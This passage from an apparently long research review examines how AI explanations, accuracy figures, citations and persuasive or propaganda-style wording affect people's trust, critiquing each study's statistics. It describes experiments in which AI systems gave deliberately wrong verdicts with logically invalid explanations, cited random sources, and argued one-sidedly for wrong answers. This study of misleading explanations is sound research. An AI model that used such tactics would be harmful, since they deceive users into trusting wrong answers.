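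The second row of the table gives the paper's measure of over-reliance, which is the share of people's wrong decisions in which they had followed the model. This measure can mislead. Suppose the model is wrong about four of the eight candidates. Someone who always follows it makes four errors and scores 100%. Someone who follows it on only one of those four, and on every correct prediction, makes one error and also scores 100%. The share of the model's wrong predictions that people accepted would have been a clearer measure.

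Participants judged 66.6% of the candidates correctly and agreed with the model on 73.9%. Together with the over-reliance figures, this suggests that the model was right about only four or five of the eight candidates. It would usually have been right about seven or eight in a random sample of that size. Anyone who followed the model because it was 93.7% accurate was relying on a true figure that did not apply to the cases on the screen. That mistake is reasonable, so "unjustified" is a slightly harsh description of the resulting trust.

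### Fairness ratings and who noticed the bias

The evidence that the statistics made the model look fair is weaker. Participants answered four questions about fairness on seven-point scales. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the displays on gender bias (p = .48), bias in general (p = .16) or ethics (p = .13).

Ratings of racial fairness did differ between displays (p = .035), averaging 3.9 with the basic display and 4.8 with each of the others. This difference would not be statistically significant after correcting for the four questions asked. If it is real, the accuracy statistics were enough to produce it, because adding the histograms and similar candidates did not raise the rating further.

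With about 28 people per arm, the study had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two displays only if the difference was at least about three-quarters of a standard deviation, so the null results are inconclusive. Average ratings on all four questions were somewhat more favourable with more information, but these tests do not establish the paper's claim that extra information made people more likely to rate the model as fair and unbiased.

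In their written answers, 12 of the 28 people with the basic display mentioned a possible problem with race or gender. Eight of them said that important information was missing. Both comments were less common with the other two displays. This is consistent with the idea that a full display makes people feel that nothing is missing, but counts this small can easily differ by chance.

Only three of the 83 participants, one with each display, partly identified what drove the predictions, and nobody got it completely right. One person wrote that the model was fair because "it has no racial or gender bias". A law student thought it was unfair because test scores and class rank cannot fully predict who will pass, but the model used neither.

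Everyone had some chance to discover the rule, because every candidate the model failed was a Black man. But people saw one candidate at a time, so they had to compare candidates across screens to notice the pattern.

### Irrelevant to which question?

The histograms and similar candidates do not explain the model's predictions, so they are superfluous technical detail. But they are relevant to whether a candidate will pass, because grades and test scores predict the result, and the results of similar people may too. Participants had to judge whether each candidate would pass, so some of the extra agreement with the model may have come from people who used this information sensibly and reached the same answer.

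This cannot be the whole explanation, because people with the full display also made a larger share of their errors by following the model. Comparing the groups' accuracy in judging candidates would help to settle the question, but the paper gives only the combined figure of 66.6%.

The full display was also longer, more visual and more technical than the others, and it contained real people's results. Any of these differences could have raised trust. Correll and colleagues suggest that the extra information either soothed people, as Weller had warned in 2017, or numbed them, but the experiment cannot distinguish between the two. Testing a display padded with an equal amount of obviously unrelated material, such as the history of the bar exam, would show how much volume alone contributes.

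### Trust junk

The term "trust junk" comes from *Trust Junk and Evil Knobs* (Wall, Matzen and colleagues, 2024), which defines it as a visualisation that people use to increase trust although it "has no meaningful connection with the underlying model or data". The name is modelled on "chart junk", the decoration that clutters graphs.

Their examples include a respected organisation's logo on a chart, and a list of papers about techniques similar to the one a developer used, which may reassure users without helping them understand the model. They also mention placebo buttons, like those at some pedestrian crossings that do nothing when pressed.

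Wall and colleagues reviewed 65 papers and identified nine common claims about what increases trust in AI systems, such as reporting high accuracy, explaining how a model works, showing where it came from and offering more views of the data. They compare each design choice to a knob that can be turned up too far. Moderate emphasis on an accuracy figure gives users realistic expectations, but too much leads them to overlook errors, and a dishonest designer can invent the figure altogether.

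The 93.7% is true of the model, so by this definition it fits what Wall and colleagues call trust distortion better than it fits trust junk. In trust distortion, real information leads people to trust a system too much or too little. The university's name is a clearer case of junk. The distinction matters to designers because they could delete a logo without losing anything, but they would have to add a benchmark and results for each group to make the accuracy figure useful.

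Wall and colleagues say that their framework still needs validation. Some of the research they review shows that more information does not always increase trust. In a study of COVID-19 forecasts, people most trusted simple charts with a single forecast or a shaded range, but these charts led to poor predictions of the trend in deaths. When charts displayed several forecasts, trust and performance rose with the number of forecasts but stopped improving after six to nine. The effect of the full bar-exam display may therefore depend on how much information it added and what was already shown.

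### Showing people what drives a biased model

Correll and colleagues did not include a display that revealed the relevant facts, so nobody can tell whether participants would have turned against the model if they had known how it worked.

A larger study of a biased loan model suggests that they would. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025), 818 people, mostly without expertise in machine learning, each saw seven decisions from a model that approved loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women in a test set. Charts showed how features such as education, working hours and sex had affected each decision. One of the seven examples compared a man and a woman who differed only in sex but received different decisions.

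Across existing chart types, people with a better understanding of the model trusted it less (a correlation of −0.28). A statistical analysis suggested this was because they noticed more bias. Kaufman and colleagues then ran three experiments, each comparing two versions of the survey. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

| Change | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| State each feature's influence explicitly | +0.22 | −0.26 |
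| Use a fairer model with the same kind of display | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Use a busier display with the same biased model | −0.27 | +0.20 |

The last row is closest to the bar-exam study. The busier display added pop-up charts showing what the model would have predicted for other values of each feature, while the simpler display removed the axes. People who saw the busier display perceived less bias and trusted the model more, although the model behaved the same way in both and both groups understood it almost equally well.

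However, each version had only about 75 participants. A difference of 0.20 standard deviations between groups of that size would ordinarily give a p-value of about .2, but the paper reports p < .001. The analysis apparently treated each person's seven answers as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The fairer model's effect on trust is the only figure in the table that looks secure. People trusted that model more even though it was slightly less accurate than the biased one (79.0% vs. 81.4%).

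Self-interest may affect trust more than any of these design choices. People who thought the model would give them a loan, or agreed that it should refuse them one, trusted it 1.26 standard deviations more than others did. This is a correlation, and people who already trusted the model may have been more willing to agree with it.

### Reading intelligence into unexplained numbers

The statistics on the bar-exam dashboard had labels, but *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) found that some people were impressed even by numbers whose meaning they did not know. Participants imagined being stranded on another planet while robots fetched food across a field of boulders and a river of lava. They watched videos of three robots making identical moves. One gave reasons for its moves, another only announced each move ("I will move right"), and the third displayed unlabelled numbers.

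The numbers were Q-values, a learning algorithm's estimates of how good each available action is. The robot takes the action with the highest value. Even with labels, the values would show only which action the robot rated highest, not why.

The participants were 96 students taking a university course in AI and 83 online workers with no AI background. They ranked the robots on intelligence, understandability and friendliness, and on how much confidence they had in each one and how willing they were to give it a second chance. Overall, the robot that gave reasons ranked first and the one that displayed numbers ranked last.

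The one exception was that the AI students ranked the robot with the numbers as more intelligent than the one that announced its moves (p = .011), although they found it harder to understand (p = .002). All three robots ran on the same algorithm, but several of these students thought the numbers were evidence of an algorithm at work or could help them debug the robot later.

The workers without an AI background had no clear preference on intelligence and ranked the robot with the numbers last on the other four questions. Some still took its obscurity as a sign of intelligence. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent". Readers similarly accept jargon in place of a missing part of an explanation.

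Ehsan and colleagues conclude that both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers. The rankings support this only for the AI students, and only on intelligence. For the other group, the evidence is selected comments, with no count of how many people shared these views.

The people with more training were more impressed by the numbers. Similarly, in the 2008 neuroscience experiment, irrelevant remarks about the brain appealed to students taking a neuroscience course but not to experts. A course may teach people to associate a certain kind of detail with good work before they can judge whether the detail is useful. Ehsan and colleagues did not include experienced AI researchers, so their study cannot show whether the appeal of the numbers fades with expertise.

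### Harm without intent to deceive

The researchers in the robot experiment included the numbers in good faith and did not expect them to raise anyone's opinion of the robot. *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) uses an early account of the same experiment to introduce the term "explainability pitfall" for a harmful effect of an explanation that its designers neither intended nor anticipated. Dark patterns, by contrast, are deliberate, but a pitfall can become one if someone learns of it and exploits it.

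The experiment is weaker as evidence of harm than as an illustration of the idea. Ehsan and Riedl describe the result as over-reliance on numbers, but participants only watched videos and ranked robots, and never had to decide whether to follow one.

The bar-exam study measured something closer to harm, though its displays were designed to mislead. Correll and colleagues argue that honest teams could build similarly misleading displays, which is plausible because XAI displays ordinarily include accuracy scores, histograms and similar cases. A team that had never checked its model for discrimination could produce almost the same dashboard without meaning to hide anything, so one could not tell from the designers' motives whether it misleads people.

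Ehsan and Riedl recommend testing explanations on different kinds of users, because pitfalls become visible only when people react to an explanation. They also propose training for designers and users, and designs that encourage people to reflect before accepting an explanation. One such design would let users ask what the system would have done if something had been different. They did not test any of these proposals.

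The what-if question would suit the bar-exam model particularly well. Changing a Black man's grades from the worst in his class to the best would leave the prediction at "fail", while changing just his race or just his sex would change it to "pass".

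## Explanations written by language models, read by people and by other models

Researchers wrote or drew most of the explanations in the experiments so far. A language model can now write a fluent reason for any answer in seconds, even a wrong one. Several recent experiments have tested how these explanations affect people, and one has tested how they affect other language models.

Most of these experiments compare an answer with an explanation to the same answer without one. They measure the explanation's total effect, so they cannot separate the effect of its presence from the effect of its content. They can show whether explanations help readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

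### Exam answers that readers could not check

The participants in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* judged whether the language model DeepSeek R1 had correctly answered mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. They had finished high school and knew enough science to follow an explanation, but usually not enough to solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

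There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answers, and each of the others also saw one kind of text:

- Reasoning trace: the raw text that R1 had produced before giving its answer.
- Summary: a shorter version of the trace, written by another model.
- One-sided argument: a case for the answer, which another model wrote afterwards.
- Two-sided argument: a case for and against the answer, also written afterwards.

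| Text shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| One-sided argument | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Two-sided argument | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong ones by 4, and were the only kind of text that raised acceptance of wrong answers. Text that persuaded people without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones would raise acceptance of both by similar amounts.

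The paper's abstract nevertheless calls both kinds "persuasive but not informative". The paper's measure of false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, doesn't support this. That share was highest for people who saw only the answer (47%) and between 41% and 44% in the other groups.

Each percentage in the table comes from only about 100 judgments. The gap is 14.6 points wider for two-sided arguments than for answers alone, with a 95% confidence interval of about −5 to 34 points. Two-sided arguments are promising, and the researchers recommend them, but the experiment is too small to show that they work better than the other texts.

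Participants also said whether each text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They found 83% of the one-sided arguments and 57% of the reasoning traces helpful. But a different model wrote the one-sided arguments after R1 had answered, so the arguments could not show how R1 got there. The traces come from the process that produced the answer, though they may not describe it faithfully.

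People accepted the answer 87% of the time when they called the trace helpful and 36% of the time when they did not. They were less accurate when they found it helpful (56% against 67%). These are correlations, and someone who has already decided that an answer is right may call the trace helpful for that reason.

### Neutral and propagandistic wording

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more persuasive wording makes people follow an AI system more often. The 320 participants judged either whether an American earned more than $108,000 a year or whether a student had passed a course. For each case, they saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time.

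A quarter of the participants saw nothing else. The others also saw an explanation that the researchers had asked GPT-4o to write in a neutral style, a persuasive style, or a style of "propaganda and logical fallacies". For one student, the neutral version cited no failed classes, few absences and a wish to go to university. The propaganda version used much the same facts but dismissed any doubt as "a baseless attack".

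Marusich and colleagues found that people relied on the AI more when its prediction came with a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone (p = .03). The rise was less certain for persuasive explanations (p < .09), and propaganda-style explanations produced no clear rise. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = .44). The researchers had instead predicted that stronger persuasion would make people follow the AI more and decide less accurately.

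People followed the system more often, but their decisions did not improve, even though the system was mostly correct. This was apparently because they also followed more of its wrong predictions. In an exploratory analysis, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, which would offset the gain in correct decisions.

The accuracy result does not show that the explanations were harmless or useless. With 80 people per style, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations between two styles, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. Participants also learned after every choice whether they had been right, which may have weakened the effect of the wording.

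The neutral explanations, which raised reliance most clearly, added little to what was already on the screen. The table listed the student's absences and past failures, and most readers know that these affect grades. However, without a placebic arm, the study cannot show that restating these facts was enough to raise reliance.

### Citations that readers do not open

Readers can check a citation, but those who don't learn only that the system has attached a source to its answer. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested whether this is enough to raise trust.

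In one study, 303 participants each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. Each citation was a bracketed number that showed its web address only when the participant hovered over it. Some participants got citations to pages that a web search had found for the answer, and others got citations to random pages found for other people's questions.

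ChatGPT wrote each answer first, and the website then searched for pages that matched it, so even the valid citations were not the sources of the answers.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The gain of about 0.4 points was statistically significant but small, at less than a fifth of a standard deviation. Going from one citation to five made no significant difference.

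Ding and colleagues report that citations raised trust even when they were random, but this is less certain. In their analysis, citations added 0.39 points and making them random took away 0.27, leaving a gain of about 0.13. Judging from the spread of the ratings, the standard error of that gain is about 0.1, so the true gain could easily be zero. Taken at face value, these estimates mean that the content of the citations (0.27) affected trust more than their presence (0.13).

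However, most participants could not have known whether their citations were valid or random. The two looked the same unless a participant moved the mouse over a citation, which happened for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8%).

The checked answers alone did not produce the difference of 0.27. For them to have done so, checking a random citation would have had to lower trust by nearly three points, but answers with random citations that people had checked averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 points below the average for all answers with citations. People who had checked a random citation also did not trust later answers less.

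Most of the difference between valid and random citations must therefore have another cause, probably chance differences between the 110 people who got valid ones and the 87 who got random ones. The analysis treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which exaggerates the significance of such differences. If the difference is mostly chance, the effect of having any citations at all is closer to the full 0.4 points. Part of that effect may come from timing, because answers with citations took slightly longer to appear, which might have made them seem better researched.

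Participants who checked citations trusted the answers less. Ding and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that trusting someone means not monitoring them. But participants chose whether to check, so their doubts may have come first. When they checked random citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations (p = .38). This is consistent with an irrelevant source raising trust only until someone looks at it, but there were too few such answers to be sure.

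Interviews in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) suggest why a citation might persuade readers who don't open it. One of the eight interviewees said a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". The same person had received links to websites that did not exist. Another said they would probably skip checking when in a rush.

In a survey of 1,000 American AI users for the same paper, about 95% said they verified answers some of the time. That is compatible with Ding's figures, because 42% of the people who got citations checked at least one, though they left more than 90% of the answers unchecked.

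Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 5,151 people each saw one example of a chatbot's answer, with or without sources or a statement of confidence. These additions had small effects on people's first impressions, but the effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Sources and statements of confidence may therefore matter most when users never learn whether an answer is right, as in the nutrition app.

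In *Search Arena* (2025), a study of language models that search the web, people preferred answers with more citations. The association was almost as strong for citations that did not support the claim beside them (a coefficient of 0.27) as for those that did (0.29). Many of the unsupportive sources were loosely related to the topic, so readers could easily have mistaken them for support. The study did not randomise citations, so answers with more of them may have been better in other ways.

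The layout of citations may also influence people's opinions without changing their ratings much. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025) compared four ways of displaying sources with a version that showed no sources. The designs had limited effects on perceived credibility and satisfaction, but a permanent sidebar of sources made people agree more with claims about the topic.

### Reasons that do not support the verdict

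An explanation can contain specific claims and still give no reason to believe its conclusion. Suppose an AI system says that a headline about a city banning bicycles is true "because the city has had many bicycle accidents". The accidents may be real, but they do not show that the city banned bicycles. Such an explanation is logically invalid, meaning that its conclusion could be false even if the reasons it gives were true.

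Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested whether people notice flawed explanations. In the news part of the study, 589 people rated headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict on each and could then change their rating. Some also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model. Some verdicts were deliberately wrong, and some of the explanations for them were logically invalid.

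When the AI called a false headline true, people believed the headline less if the explanation was invalid than if it was valid (coefficient −0.35, p = .02). When the AI called a true headline false, the explanation's validity had no significant effect on belief (−0.31, p = .13).

The second result fits poorly with a general loss of credibility. If people had recognized that the arguments against true headlines were invalid, they should have believed those headlines more, but the estimate suggests they believed them less. People may have become more doubtful of any headline that came with a confusing explanation, whether the AI had argued for or against it.

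Another problem is that the study used 28 headlines, each with one deceptive explanation, so only about seven explanations fell into each combination of true or false headline and valid or invalid reasoning. Thousands of ratings of so few explanations cannot show whether the result would hold for others. The evidence that people discount invalid reasons is therefore limited, and it comes from reasons that had content, not from empty ones.

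### An explanation written for a different week

Researchers increasingly use language models to grade text, including explanations of AI output. In an earlier study, language models scored explanations based on feature attributions at 4.0 to 4.8 out of 5 for qualities like plausibility and coherence. Lukassen and colleagues then tested whether explanations of this quality help a reader do anything.

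Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the explanations and made all 2,730 judgments, with no human participants. The researchers told the models that their knowledge of machine learning was limited, so that they would stand in for ordinary readers.

The explanations were about a model that predicted the weekly electricity use of a house near Paris. For one week in November 2009, it predicted 175 kWh. According to GPT-4o's explanation, the time of year had raised the prediction and recent consumption had lowered it. GPT-4o also suggested a margin of 25 kWh either way. The house used 208 kWh, which was outside that margin.

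In the main task, a judge estimated the prediction's error as under 5%, 5% to 15%, 15% to 30%, or at least 30%, and rated its own confidence from 1 to 5.

To test whether content mattered, the researchers added a placebo arm. They shuffled the explanations for the 60 test weeks so that each one appeared beside a different week. A judge might see the figures for a week in July next to an explanation of the prediction for a week in November. In all three arms, the judges also saw the model's inputs, the feature attributions and figures on the model's past accuracy.

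| Explanation | Judgments | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 0.450 | 3.81 |
| Real | 240 | 0.479 | 3.95 |
| Placebo | 240 | 0.458 | 3.90 |

Neither real nor placebo explanations clearly improved accuracy (p = .71). Compared with no explanation, real explanations raised confidence by 0.14 points (p = .002) and placebo explanations raised it by 0.09, a borderline result (p = .051). The 0.05-point difference between the two was not significant (p = .12), and Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the text's presence, not its content, raised confidence.

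That conclusion is too strong, because the researchers tested equivalence only for accuracy and did not establish it. They required 95% of the estimated probability to lie within a narrow band around no difference, but only 43% did. The two kinds of explanation may therefore differ on either measure.

The first of the paper's five experiments also compared real explanations with none, using the same task and the same 60 weeks. Average confidence rose from 3.81 to 3.92, but the difference was far from significant (p = .62). If the effect of a real explanation is this unstable, a borderline effect of a placebo needs replicating before anyone relies on it.

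Numbers had a clearer effect than prose in that experiment. Adding both feature attributions and accuracy figures to the model's inputs and prediction raised the judges' confidence from 3.33 to 3.81 (p < .0001) but did not significantly improve their accuracy.

### Two judges who responded differently

The averages also hide a difference between the two models:

| Judge | No explanation | Real | Placebo |
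|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.62 | 3.90 | 3.71 |
| GPT-4o | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.09 |

DeepSeek-R1's confidence rose mainly when the explanation matched the week, with a presence effect of 0.09 and a content effect of 0.19. GPT-4o's confidence didn't change with real explanations and rose slightly with mismatched ones. Neither model follows the average pattern, in which real and mismatched explanations raise confidence by similar amounts.

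More test weeks would not solve this problem, because the study would still have only two readers. Both are models released in 2024 and early 2025, and newer models may respond differently.

The instructions may also have influenced the result. They allowed the judges to use any explanation provided to understand the model's reasoning, but included no warning that the explanation might belong to another week. A person whose colleague gave them a document with similar instructions would probably also assume it was the right one.

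Lukassen and colleagues relate their result to the copying-machine experiment, but call the link tentative because their judges were not people. They think human readers might be even more easily impressed by fluent text. That is plausible but not safe to assume, because the people who saw meaningless boxes on pictures of cats and dogs lowered their opinion of the classifier.

The researchers tried two other tasks. In the first, judges predicted how the model's output would change if its inputs changed. In the second, they studied five example predictions, with or without explanations, and then judged a new one. Accuracy was slightly higher with explanations in both tasks (0.579 against 0.533 in the first, and 0.405 against 0.364 in the second), but neither difference was significant, and the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a useful benefit.

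### Unusual inputs

The clearest effect on accuracy was harmful. Lukassen and colleagues altered the inputs for all 60 weeks so that recent electricity use looked abnormally low in the cold season and abnormally high in the warm season. For a winter week, the previous week's figure might be about 51 kWh, when the house normally averaged about 177. The prediction model then made its forecast from these false figures, and the language models explained that forecast.

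The judges had to decide whether each prediction was reliable. The table shows how often they answered "unreliable", which was correct only for the altered weeks:

| Inputs | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| Altered | 30.0% | 15.0% |

Explanations halved the share of altered weeks that the judges caught. The explanations described the model's calculation as if its inputs were sensible, although a model with general knowledge of energy use could have pointed out that something was wrong.

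Lukassen and colleagues describe this as a reduced ability to detect unreliable predictions, but the judges also called fewer ordinary weeks unreliable. A standard measure of how well someone separates two kinds of case, d′, is about 1.1 both with and without explanations. The explanations seem to have made the judges more likely to accept any prediction, without making them worse at telling the two kinds of week apart. The judges still missed more of the bad predictions when they had explanations.

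Nearly all of the change came from DeepSeek-R1, which caught 55% of the altered weeks when there were no explanations and 29% when there were. GPT-4o caught almost none either way, so its detection rate could hardly fall. The experiment had no placebo arm, so it cannot show whether an explanation for a different week would have had the same effect.

### Which texts were empty and which were wrong

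These studies are easy to lump together as evidence about uninformative explanations, but their texts failed in different ways:

| Text | What it gave the reader | Empty or wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided argument for a wrong exam answer | New claims that supported a false conclusion | Wrong |
| Neutral explanation in Marusich and colleagues | Mostly facts already in the table | Nearly empty |
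| Unopened citation in Ding and colleagues | A number in brackets | Nearly empty |
| Opened random citation in Ding and colleagues | The address of an unrelated page | Irrelevant |
| Invalid explanation in Danry and colleagues | Claims that did not support the verdict | Irrelevant, for a wrong verdict |
| Real explanation in Lukassen and colleagues | Mostly figures the judge already had | Nearly empty |
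| Placebo in Lukassen and colleagues | Figures for another week | Wrong |
| Explanation of an altered week | An account of the model's calculation, with no warning about its inputs | Incomplete |

The labels in the electricity study are almost the reverse of those in this report. Its real explanations mostly restated attributions and accuracy figures that the judge could already see, so they were close to placebic for that judge. Replacing them with the placebo explanations therefore substituted a mismatch for a restatement and removed little useful content.

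An empty explanation would have told the judge only that the model had used recent consumption and the time of year to calculate its best estimate. Lukassen and colleagues did not test such an explanation, and none of the experiments with human readers included one.
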